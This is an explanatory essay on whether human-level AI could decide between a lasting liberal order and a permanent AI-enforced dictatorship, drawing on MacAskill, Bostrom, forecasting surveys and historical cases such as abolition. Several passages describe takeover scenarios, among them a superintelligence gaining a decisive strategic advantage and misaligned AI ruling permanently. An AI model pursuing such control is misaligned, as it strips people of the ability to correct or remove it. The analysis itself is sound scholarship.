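# Human-level AI as a turning point between a liberal future and a single-ideology dictatorship

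## The claim and what it assumes

Human-level AI, also known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that its arrival could determine civilisation's political order for a very long time. In one of the two outcomes they consider, societies stay free, and people can replace their rulers, live by different values, and undo their mistakes. In the other, a person or group that nobody can remove uses AI to impose a single ideology, and the regime does not weaken and fall as past dictatorships have. On this view, civilisation turns towards one of these outcomes around the time human-level AI arrives, and what people do then helps decide which.

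Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human or human organisation. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes are likely than before; human extinction would be the clearest example. Longtermism is the view that effects on the very distant future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. Many writers who make the claim are longtermists, and to them it matters enormously whether a regime lasts a century or a million years. The claim does not depend on longtermism, though, because someone who cares only about people alive today also has enough reason to fear a dictator nobody can remove.

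### Where the claim comes from

The idea that the present centuries are decisive is older than the worry about AI and dictatorship. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and he therefore considered the part of moral theory about future generations the most important. In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He argued that science and technology had changed the world faster than ever before and would soon let people transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. If humanity acted wisely for a few centuries, he thought, it would survive its most dangerous period, and its descendants could spread through the galaxy.

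In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), William MacAskill, also an Oxford philosopher, collected these remarks and pointed out that Parfit's books assert the claim without arguing for it. The one argument he found is from a 2015 talk, in which Parfit said that an asteroid or some other disaster could end human history while everybody lives on one planet, and that the danger falls once people have settled others. This argument is about survival and doesn't involve AI or who governs the survivors.

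MacAskill distinguishes two pictures of why the present might matter so much. In the first, which he calls the Time of Perils after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has gained the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to control that power. In the second, which he calls Value Lock-In, somebody will invent a technology that lets the people or machines in charge at the time keep their values in force indefinitely. The claim about freedom and dictatorship belongs to the second picture, which MacAskill associates most closely with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

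Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave human-level machine intelligence a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and suggested that superintelligence might follow fairly soon. In the scenario most closely tied to the book, an AI system repeatedly improves its own intelligence, using each gain to make the next, and surpasses all of humanity combined within perhaps days or weeks. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well obtain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to take control of the world. Its goals would then determine what happens to every resource within reach. Because a machine rules in this scenario, human preferences count only if people have managed to align it.

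MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) gave human rulers a larger role. The economist Robin Hanson's review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), quotes at length from the book, including passages on three ways people in power might extend their values. They could build AI agents that share their goals, write the goals into an AI system directly, or copy their own minds into computers. Because software does not age and can be copied almost perfectly, MacAskill concluded that "the ruling ideology could in principle persist as long as civilization does." He did not think this required a sudden leap to superintelligence or a single AI system. He thought values would last longer if one set of them dominated the globe, since no rival would remain to displace it, and that conquest might well be the most likely way for that to happen.

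Hanson objected that immortality produces neither stable values nor a takeover. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software lasts too, but people keep altering it. A world of many competing immortals is also easy to imagine. MacAskill's claim requires a power that keeps its values fixed and imposes them everywhere. The only scenario Hanson could find that might produce one was Bostrom's rapid leap, which Hanson doubts. His objection shows that several separate things must be true at once for the claim to hold, but does not refute it.

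### The six premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The long-run political order of civilisation is still open.
2. Human-level AI makes it feasible for a political order to last for a very long time.
3. Human-level AI lets a small group take a state, or keep one, against the will of everybody else.
4. Human-level AI lets one power dominate the world.
5. A liberal order, in which people can peacefully replace their rulers and policies, could also survive the arrival of human-level AI.
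6. The decision falls in this period, and people living in it are able to affect the result.

The fullest defence of the first two premises is Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which uses the same definition of human-level AI. The paper opens with ways premise 1 could be false. Humanity might be almost certain to die out within a million years. Evolution might drive all intelligent life towards maximal reproduction, whatever anyone now prefers. Or moral reflection might eventually lead everybody to the same goal. In each case the long-run outcome is already fixed, and today's politics affects only how it is reached. Conversely, premise 2 would be false if the choices of intelligent beings never became predictable even a thousand years ahead. The paper takes a position between these, that important features of the future are undetermined now but could become determined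 relatively soon. It concedes, though, that almost nobody might want to build an institution that its own founders could not later change, and that most people might come to agree about what is good if they thought for long enough.

Their case for premise 2 is that AI could store an institution's goals exactly and do all the work of carrying them out, so the institution would not have to trust human successors with either. They claim this for roughly human-level systems, without relying on Bostrom's leap to superintelligence, which partly answers Hanson. They also say that this ability might come some time after the first human-level AI, and that it requires a solution to alignment, which nobody yet has. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that if developers keep building more capable systems without one, misaligned AI could rule permanently, which is neither of the two futures in the claim. A dictator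 and a free society both need AI that does what they want, so the argument about human rulers assumes that somebody makes alignment work at least tolerably well.

Premises 3 and 4 are distinct because a group can capture a government without conquering its neighbours. They also have different implications for how long a regime could last. The strongest conclusion in *AGI and Lock-in* is that an institution could pursue its agenda for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This applies where most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution and let it defend itself. Such an agreement would not require conquest. The authors suspect that much less might be enough for stability in practice, but that is a conjecture, and their main argument assumes dominance.

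The claim needs premise 5 because if human-level AI made free societies impossible, the claim would only be a forecast of their end. *AGI and Lock-in* gives some grounds for the premise, since the tools that could preserve a tyrant's creed could also serve an institution meant to keep decisions democratic. MacAskill's 2022 book calls a difficulty with this kind of solution the "lock-in paradox", because people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to do that is itself a likely source of the lock-in MacAskill fears.

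Premise 6 has two parts, and the second is easy to overlook. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape the whole future of humanity but no way of knowing it. That person lived at a pivotal time but was not influential in MacAskill's sense, because nobody in that position could have used resources to do good in expectation. MacAskill thinks it quite unlikely that the present is the most influential time ever. Premise 6 is a weaker claim, which could be true even if another century offered a better opportunity.

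### What follows from fewer than six

Much of what people fear, or hope for, needs only part of the argument.

| Conclusion | Premises needed |
| --- | --- |
| A small group could seize one country, or make itself irremovable there | 3 |
| A national dictatorship could far outlast its predecessors | 2, 3 |
| One ideology could rule the world for a very long time | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| A free society could last for a very long time | 1, 2, 5 |
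| Human-level AI is a turning point between the two futures, and people now can influence the outcome | 1 to 6 |

A national dictatorship does not need world dominance, but its neighbours could invade it, outgrow it or shelter its exiles. Premise 2 is therefore harder to establish for a single country than for a power with no rivals. The difference may matter little to the citizens, because an eighty-year regime would last for most of their lives. Someone who rejects premise 4 and has no opinion about the next million years can still think it urgent to stop an AI-assisted coup.

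The full claim is much easier to doubt because it depends on all six premises. If someone gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six are true is about 26 per cent. That would be a very high probability for something this consequential, but it is far lower than the confidence each premise might inspire on its own. Even if all six are true, they establish only a possibility, because premises 2 to 5 concern what people could do with human-level AI, not whether anyone would choose to do it.

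### How near human-level AI is

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses "AGI" for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that such AI arrives before 2028, provided nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. They all also thought that, in 2027, AI would probably become good enough at research that a company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50 per cent chance of reaching that milestone before 2029. The forecasters were influenced most by a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making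 progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The forecasters released their post in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion. They have not yet worked out why their earlier model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large acceleration by November.

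The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much slower forecast. It surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) from 20 April to 11 May. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065; the superforecasters' median was 2047. The experts' figures therefore imply an overall chance of only about 40 per cent by 2050. The panel answered before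 METR's report, and there are signs that its dates are too late. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored forecasts against the previous eighteen months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most, with AI experts closer but still too slow. This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, though hardly all the way to 2027, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes from a review of five groups of forecasters that none is especially reliable. Both definitions also leave out physical work, so either milestone could arrive before human-level AI in the full sense. For premise 6, the fast forecast leaves a year or two to prepare, and the slow one leaves a quarter of a century or more.

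## What the two futures are

A liberal order has competitive elections, separated powers, individual rights and markets, and its people can peacefully replace their rulers and policies. This definition describes institutions and leaves open the question of flourishing, or how good the future is if civilisation survives, since a free society can waste its opportunities and an unfree one could in principle treat its people well.

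Goldstein and Salib also separate the question of the best institutions from that of the best outcomes in *Liberalism Forever*, which defends markets and democracy as the way to run the far future. They favour liberal institutions because they expect them to produce more good than any alternative. They concede that liberalism might achieve only 10 per cent of the physically possible value, but would still choose it if nothing else did better.

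### How good a rich, free society would be

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) considers both the chance that humanity avoids catastrophes such as extinction and the value of the future if it does. He illustrates this with an 80 per cent chance of survival and a surviving future only 10 per cent as good as it could be, figures he describes as close to his own views. Removing every risk to survival would then gain 2 per cent of the best feasible value (0.2 × 0.1), while making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9). These figures show only the room for improvement. MacAskill is less sure that anyone can achieve the improvement, which he regards as the strongest argument against his view.

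*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines a scale for figures like 10 per cent. Extinction has value 0, and the best feasible future, which the essay places at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has value 1. Any other future has value p if having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and probability 1 − p of extinction. The essay calls a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least 0.5 and a "eutopia" if it is worth at least 0.9. *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of the essay, places the extinction in this gamble a few hundred years from now, so that the comparison excludes the deaths of people now alive.

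Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Someone with the outlook they call "easygoing liberalism" would consider this future at least mostly great, because people have plenty and live as they choose. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it could easily fall far short of that.

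Their first reason is historical. Since farming began, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid social hierarchy. Moral beliefs, rather than a shortage of resources, sustained these wrongs, and even the victims often did not see them as wrong. Today's world is far richer, yet tens of billions of farm animals live in misery every year, and their suffering may offset most or all of the gain in human wellbeing.

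Voters in a free society of the future could make similar mistakes about digital minds, even if their democracy is well run. If the law treats digital minds as property, their owners may give them much worse lives than they could have had. If owning such a being is wrong in itself, the wrong would occur on an enormous scale even if they enjoyed their work. Giving them full rights is also dangerous, because they could multiply much faster than people and soon hold most of the votes. Anybody who thinks distinctively human values matter might regard that result as the loss of nearly everything worthwhile.

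They could also be wrong about what makes a life good. The main theories of wellbeing now recommend much the same things, such as health, education and money, but they would disagree about how to use the ability to design new minds. A civilisation with that ability could fill the world with beings in permanent bliss who know nothing and love nobody. This would be an excellent outcome if pleasure is all that matters, but it would lose almost all the value the future could have had if knowledge and friendship matter too. Similar disagreements arise over how many people there should be and who should own other star systems, and often no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view. A broadly liberal society might even ban the most valuable experiences, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs.

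Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a single flaw could remove much of the future's value, because that value may behave like a product of several factors. In their example, six factors average 0.78, but one of them is 0.03, so their product is only 0.021. They also give a toy model with N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes the expected value 0.5ᴺ. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03, a future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th scores 0.48. These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that each factor can fall anywhere in that range, independently of the rest. A society that kept all five at 0.9 would score 0.59, and an easygoing liberal can reply that freedom and wealth keep the factors high.

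### The case for the easygoing view

If common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.5, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better than that utopia for certain. This is hard to believe, and the easygoing liberal can fairly suspect that a theory with this result contains a mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that the result is not intuitive, but add that calling the gamble better does not commit anyone to taking it.

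One questionable assumption is that value keeps growing in proportion to resources. If it does, an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because people could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that value could still be practically proportional to resources even if it has a ceiling and more happy people eventually hardly improve things. This holds if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity could then change the total value only slightly, and a short enough piece of the curve relating value to resources is practically straight.

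If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how one combines good things with bad ones. If one totals them separately, with a ceiling on each, a civilisation spread over 10²² stars would fail to be mostly great if it used one part in 10²² of its resources badly, because that part is a whole star system of bad things. If one instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, common-sense utopia can be close to the best, as the easygoing liberal wants. But a future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly offset by happiness elsewhere, would then have zero value, and adding one happy solar system would make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible, and it is odd, though perhaps no odder than preferring the coin toss.

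The scale is also open to question, because it requires that for any two futures, either one is better or they are exactly equal. Someone might think that a world of contemplatives and a world of explorers would both be wonderful but cannot be ranked against each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave such views out without calling them unreasonable.

A person unsure which view is right could average them. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, someone gives equal credence to three views. Two value common-sense utopia at 0.8 and the third values it at 0.0001, so the average is about 0.53, just enough for "mostly great". But this method treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the more plausible methods make that gap larger on the third view, which sets no ceiling on value, and this would lower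 the average. They draw no strong conclusion because comparing stakes across moral theories is difficult.

Their argument is most convincing on which beings matter morally. Easygoing liberals want people to live as they choose, so a society that wrongly treated digital minds as tools would fail by their own standard. The argument about size is weaker, since it won't persuade anyone who doesn't see an empty galaxy as a loss. Moorhouse also concedes, in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best could still be wildly better than today's world, and that all the joy in it would be real.

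The reason for wanting a liberal future depends on whether the easygoing view is right. If it is, a rich and free society is itself the goal. If it is wrong, such a society and a fairly comfortable dictatorship might both score close to zero, and freedom would matter mainly as a way to find something better. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes two routes to a great future: most people might come to the right moral view and act on it, or some might do so and trade with the rest. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* lists things that could block the second route, including threats, concentrated power and a majority that forbids the trades. Liberal institutions guard against concentrated power, but they can still let a majority ban what a minority values most.

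### What makes a regime a single-ideology dictatorship

A single-ideology dictatorship is rule by a person or group that nobody can remove and that allows only one set of values to direct society. A regime can meet one part of this definition without the other. Many dictators have had no ideology beyond staying in power. The Soviet Communist Party kept its official doctrine through several changes of leader, including the forced removal of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another essay in the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill writes that the persistence of values matters much more for the long run than the survival of a particular ruler or regime.

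An authoritarian regime monopolises political power and punishes challengers but leaves much of ordinary life alone. A totalitarian regime tries to direct everything, including what people believe, usually through an official ideology, mass organisations and surveillance. The Khmer Rouge, for example, abolished religion in Cambodia and purged their own party. A totalitarian regime that nobody can remove meets the definition of a single-ideology dictatorship, but only some authoritarian regimes do. A junta that let churches, firms and families pursue different values would not meet it, though its subjects would still have lost their liberal order.

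A regime can also meet the definition within one country or across the world. Other ideologies survive elsewhere only if the regime is limited to one country.

MacAskill thinks that, after human-level AI, the subjects of a dictatorship would be much more likely to approve of it than to hate it, because someone would have designed them to approve. Most new minds would probably be AI systems with preferences chosen by their makers, and parents or rulers might eventually choose children's preferences too. Many people instead picture a future dictatorship like the one in Margaret Atwood's novel *The Handmaid's Tale*, where much of the population secretly hates the regime. A ruler certain that nobody would ever rebel would not need to watch anyone, so MacAskill concludes that a global dictatorship need not be totalitarian.

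This follows if totalitarianism means surveillance and coercion. If it means control over belief, a designed population would be the most complete example ever. Certainty would also be hard to achieve, because nobody would have designed the people born before the technology arrived, and a ruler with any doubts about them would still have reason to spy. But MacAskill's example shows that a regime can be a dictatorship without misery or surveillance. People's approval doesn't prove they are free if the ruler manufactured it. The better test is whether they could remove the ruler if they came to want to.

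### Hard cases

Rule by a benevolent dictator who governs by one set of values and cannot be removed is still a single-ideology dictatorship, however well people live. People could flourish under such a ruler, so the case against it has to rest on how likely that is. Goldstein and Salib imagine a small group with good morals whose seizure of power has a 20 per cent chance of producing a society worth half of the physical maximum. The liberal alternative is certain to produce one worth 45 per cent of that maximum. If failure is worth nothing, the expected value of the seizure is only 10 per cent. The numbers are invented, and a believer in benevolent dictatorship would dispute them, but MacAskill gives reasons for pessimism. He thinks the people likely to become global dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and a dictator would never have to hear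 an opposing moral argument. He allows that a dictator might reflect or give up power, but everybody else would depend on the dictator choosing to do so.

Suppose that a democracy permanently entrenches the values its citizens hold today. If the law forbids later majorities to change the policies that express those values, the society does not fully meet the definition of a liberal order, even though voters can still dismiss governments. It is not a dictatorship either, since no irremovable person or group rules. Values could also become fixed without any legal restriction. Parents might design their children to agree with them, or, as MacAskill imagines, social pressure might lead people to alter their own minds so that they could never doubt the prevailing morality. Elections could then be free and every policy open to repeal, but nobody would ever want to repeal anything important. This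 society would technically meet the liberal definition yet be as fixed as any dictatorship, so liberal institutions alone do not guarantee an open future. Goldstein and Salib are not very worried about fixed values, because markets can serve people's preferences whatever those are. They admit that this is less comforting if wellbeing depends on something other than getting what one wants.

If every country became a dictatorship with its own creed, people could lose their freedom everywhere. Each regime would meet the definition at home, but no single ideology would rule the world. MacAskill thinks a division of power like this could last if defence became much easier than attack. It would preserve a little variety. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that the best number of powerholders for reaching a near-best future is about 10,000 to a million, assuming they differ from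 one another as much as two randomly chosen people do. A world of national dictators would have around two hundred. The estimate leaves out other objections to concentrated power, such as its unfairness.

A constitution that AI enforces to protect elections is harder to classify. If the AI only stops politicians from cancelling votes, jailing opponents or seizing the army, the society is a liberal order, because people can still replace their rulers and nearly all their policies. Nobody can remove the AI, but that alone doesn't make the order a dictatorship. The order becomes less liberal as the AI makes more of it permanent. Goldstein and Salib value democracy partly because people can use it to change their institutions, for instance by amending a constitution. An AI that allowed amendments by a demanding procedure would preserve this ability. If it allowed none, it would also make the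 founders' mistakes permanent, perhaps including a mistake about which minds deserve a vote.

The definition of a single-ideology dictatorship covers only human rulers, but rule by misaligned AI would closely resemble one, since nobody could remove the ruler and one set of goals would direct everything. MacAskill points out that AI that displaced humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation, so anyone who thinks the takeover would be bad in the long term must judge that civilisation worse than a human one. He suspects most readers would. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human with people who think a great future must be radically different, perhaps with other beings in charge. Both groups want to prevent obvious catastrophes from AI, but they may disagree profoundly about what should come afterwards.

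### Whether the choice is binary

The free society and the single-ideology dictatorship are only two of the possible futures. Others include extinction, rule by misaligned AI, a world of rival dictatorships, and a world like today's, in which some countries are free and others are not. Preventing a dictatorship would therefore not by itself secure a free society. Human-level AI could still be a turning point, since it might make either of the two futures far more likely to last.

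A separate dispute is over whether the value of possible futures clusters near the very good and the very bad or spreads out between them. It grew out of Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is extinction or anything else that drastically curtails humanity's potential. MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that this exclusive focus would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or comparatively worthless. They consider three reasons why futures might divide this way. Surviving societies might all converge on a near-best form. Value might have a ceiling so low that almost any lasting civilisation would get near it. Or the best use of resources might be so much better than every other use that a civilisation would achieve almost nothing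 of value unless it devoted itself to that use.

They find none of the three reasons persuasive. They reply to the first that an immortal dictator might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. The second reason limits how good the future can be but not how bad, so it suggests a long tail of terrible futures more than two clusters. They reply to the third that different groups may control different parts of space. Only some would use their share in the best way, so the total value could fall anywhere in between.

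This last reply is strongest if there are few groups. If millions of independent groups divided up space, their good and bad choices would tend to average out, and most futures that reached that point might be worth about the same. Surviving until then would matter most, much as Maxipok implies. MacAskill and Assadi also argue that someone who doesn't know which theory of value is right should average over the theories, which will give some probability to futures of middling value. They are right, but the resulting distribution could still have two large peaks.

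How probability is spread across possible futures affects what people should do. *How binary is longterm value* compares several distributions of future value with the same average, half of the maximum. If the probability sits at the two ends, preventing the worst outcomes looks especially useful. If it is spread evenly, other ways of changing civilisation's course also deserve attention. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but lock in authoritarian control, making the whole future 5 per cent less valuable. Someone who cared only about preventing existential catastrophe would support this government, even though it would lower the expected value of the future from 99 per cent of its potential to 95 per cent. On this reckoning, the government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5 per cent.

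## How far the outcome depends on chance and choice

People can secure a free future or prevent a dictatorship only if their actions can change the outcome. Premise 1 therefore requires contingency, the degree to which different events or choices would have led to a different outcome.

An outcome is contingent if different events or choices could have changed it, regardless of how predictable or important it is. The trillionth digit of pi is unpredictable to anyone who hasn't computed it, yet no event could have changed it. If a court is evenly split and everybody knows how the last judge will vote, the verdict is predictable but depends entirely on that judge. A country could easily have ended up driving on the other side of the road, and it would hardly matter. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, which matters a great deal but isn't the result of anyone's choices.

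An outcome can also depend on a choice without giving anyone a reason to choose differently. A late train changes who meets whom, and so who is born, but the driver cannot know whether the distant results will be good or bad. In his Forethought essay on persistent path dependence, MacAskill responds to people who think the effects of present actions "wash out" over long periods. He therefore looks for effects that could easily not have occurred, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that, unlike those of the late train, change how good one should expect the future to be.

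### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give a way to calculate how much of a lasting feature's value is due to one event. Let V be the total value the feature contributes if the event happens, and T the length of time it lasts. Let ΔV and ΔT be the differences the event makes to V and T, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then:

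- Significance = ΔV / ΔT
- Persistence = T
- Contingency = ΔT / T

Multiplying the three gives ΔV, the value due to the event. Contingency is 1 if the feature would never have existed without the event, and 0 if it would have lasted just as long anyway.

In their example, a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. It exists in all four periods if the event happens, but only in periods 2 and 3 if it doesn't. Persistence is therefore 4, and contingency is 1/2 because half of that duration is due to the event. The two extra periods contribute 1 + 8 = 9 units, so significance, the average per extra period, is 9/2. The product, 4 × 1/2 × 9/2, is 9, which matches the total value the event adds.

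The formula suits events whose main effect is to make something last longer. It fails if an event makes a regime crueller without changing how long it lasts, because ΔT is then zero and significance is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues offer another version that avoids this problem. It defines significance as the average value per period given the event (V/T) and contingency as the proportion of the value due to the event (ΔV/V). In the example, these are 15/4 and 9/15, and multiplying them by the persistence of 4 still gives 9.

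Uncertainty makes either version easy to misuse. Suppose that each century of a free constitution is worth one unit and that two cases are equally likely. In the first, the constitution lasts one century and would not have existed without its founders. In the second, it lasts nine centuries, but somebody else would have written it at the same time. The founders add one unit in the first case and nothing in the second, so their expected contribution is half a unit. But multiplying the average persistence of five centuries by the average contingency of 1/2 gives 2.5 units, five times the correct figure. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this error by defining contingency as the expected change in duration divided by the expected duration, which is 0.1 here. Someone estimating the stakes of an AI dictatorship could make the same mistake, since the regimes that would last longest might also be the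 ones that would have arisen anyway.

### Two urns

A simple process called a Pólya urn shows how chance can determine a long-run outcome. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The proportion of red balls eventually settles towards a fixed value. With this starting mix, that value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

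At any time, the expected final share of red equals the current share. If r of the n balls are red, the next draw adds a red ball with probability r/n, so the expected number of red balls becomes r + r/n out of n + 1, which is still a share of r/n. The expected final share is therefore 1/2 before the first draw. If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, and the expected share rises to 2/3. A red draw from an urn with 500 balls of each colour raises the expected share only from 1/2 to 501/1,001, an increase of about 0.0005. That draw follows the same rule and is just as random, but it has less than 1/300 of the effect. The final share for that urn will almost certainly be close to a half, with about a 95 per cent chance of falling between 0.47 and 0.53. This is lock-in as *AGI and Lock-in* defines it, even though nobody planned it.

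Suppose instead that each drawn ball goes back with one of the opposite colour. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds one red and two blue, so the red share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. This change of 1/6 is as large as in the Pólya urn. But the next ball is now more likely to be blue, which would add a red one. After the second draw the red share averages 5/12, and in the long run it tends to 1/2 whatever happened at the start. There are similar cases in biology, such as the crab-like bodies that several groups of crustaceans evolved separately.

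Someone who saw only the immediate effect of the first draw couldn't tell which urn it came from. Historians have a similar problem because they have only one history to study, and it hasn't finished.

MacAskill expects the variance of the future's value, a measure of how widely the possibilities spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The first draw from the two-ball Pólya urn also reduces the variance of the final share by a third, from 1/12 to 1/18, which gives a sense of how large he thinks the present opportunity is.

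The urn comparison is misleading in one respect, because an urn's earliest draws always matter most, which would make the first farmers far more influential than anybody alive today. MacAskill instead compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable until the ball drops into a slot, and to a ball that rolls over hills before it settles in a valley. In both comparisons, stability can follow thousands of years of upheaval, so the failure of past regimes to last does not by itself refute the claim about AI.

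### Whether slavery had to end

Many people now find it hard to imagine a modern world that still accepted slavery, so abolition is a useful test of how contingent a large moral change can be. In *Moral Capital*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that enlightened feeling, social change and economic interest did not make the British campaign of the 1780s inevitable. He had called it an accident. According to the *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, he withdrew the word in conversation with William MacAskill because abolition had many causes and was not random. This is consistent with his argument, since an event with many causes can still depend on each of them.

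Brown imagines that Britain and its American colonies had avoided war. The slaveholders of the southern colonies and the Caribbean would have stayed in one empire and could have lobbied together. Politicians who had only just kept the colonies would have been reluctant to attack slavery and reopen the quarrel over taxation and colonial rights. Brown also points to France, where opposing slavery brought no status or other advantage. After the revolutions there and in Haiti, opposing slavery also reminded people of turmoil and violence.

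Another historian, Michael Taylor, sees a later step as contingent too, the 1833 act that abolished slavery in most of the British Empire. The Tories had collapsed, electoral reform had produced a sympathetic House of Commons, antislavery societies kept up their pressure, and revolts by enslaved people had convinced the public that slavery could not continue. Until these conditions came together in the early 1830s, Taylor writes, defending slavery was a "tenable, popular position" for British conservatives, among others.

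The best-known economic account of British abolition is by the historian Eric Williams. He argued that American independence had weakened Britain's commitment to the West Indian sugar monopoly, and that overproduction in 1806 and 1807 then made it feasible to end the slave trade. He accepted that the abolitionists were skilful and determined, but thought they won because the nation's economic interests had shifted. If he was right, abolition might well have happened without any particular campaigner.

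Figures that MacAskill collects in What We Owe The Future are hard to reconcile with this. In 1805–06 British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar, worth about 4 per cent of Britain's national income, and British sugar consumption had grown by over a third since 1787. Emancipation was also expensive. Taxpayers gave the planters £20 million in compensation, and consumers paid 48 per cent more for sugar in the first four years of freedom than in the last four years of slavery. Few historians of slavery now defend an explicitly economic interpretation of British abolition, though Adam Hochschild, who wrote a history of the campaign, credits Williams with showing that profits from slavery helped to fund the start of the Industrial Revolution.

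Nazi Germany, an advanced industrial economy, used about eleven million forced labourers, and enslaved people in ancient Greece worked in banking, commerce and skilled crafts as well as in fields and mines. These cases count against the broader economic argument that industrial societies have no use for slaves.

On a convergence account, slavery was going to end because people gradually come to see moral truths. The philosopher Michael Huemer defends a general view of this kind, and takes the worldwide shift towards liberal values as evidence for it. The shift would be stronger evidence if many societies had made it independently, but in the case of slavery they largely didn't. The main French abolitionist society was an offshoot of the London one. In 1814, when Britain seemed ready to let France resume the slave trade, abolitionists collected about 750,000 signatures in little over a month,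 roughly one for every eight British adults. The foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, then used threats and bribes to get an international agreement against the trade.

Earlier abolitions elsewhere did not last. The Chinese usurper Wang Mang abolished slavery in AD 17 to weaken the landowning families, and several later dynasties attempted reforms. Yet soon after 1626, the registers of the rising Qing state listed more than two million slaves, alongside a common population of probably fewer than six million.

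MacAskill imagines rerunning history a hundred times, up to today's level of technology. He thinks the number of reruns in which at least 1 per cent of the world's people live in slavery would more likely than not be between ten and ninety. That range is wide, and the 1 per cent threshold is low, since about 0.5 per cent of people are already in forced labour or forced marriage.

The evidence counts heavily against Williams, but it doesn't show that slavery could have survived until today. If Britain had not acted, another country might have done so later, and how contingent abolition was depends on how much later. Suppose abolition lasts ten thousand years. If it would otherwise have come fifty years later, its contingency is 50/10,000, or 0.005, and if it would never have come, its contingency is 1. Brown and Taylor make a delay of decades easy to believe, but nobody has comparable evidence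 about what would have happened over several centuries.

### The Qin victory and what came after it

China is an example of a single ideology imposed by conquest. For several centuries before 221 BC, rival states fought while thinkers competed for the attention of their rulers. Later writers called this the period of the Hundred Schools of Thought, though there were far fewer than a hundred and they borrowed from each other. Confucians stressed ritual, family duty and moral example. Mohists wanted people to care impartially about everyone. Daoists distrusted ambition and elaborate social rules. The thinkers later labelled Legalists wanted a powerful state with strict laws, generous rewards and severe punishments.

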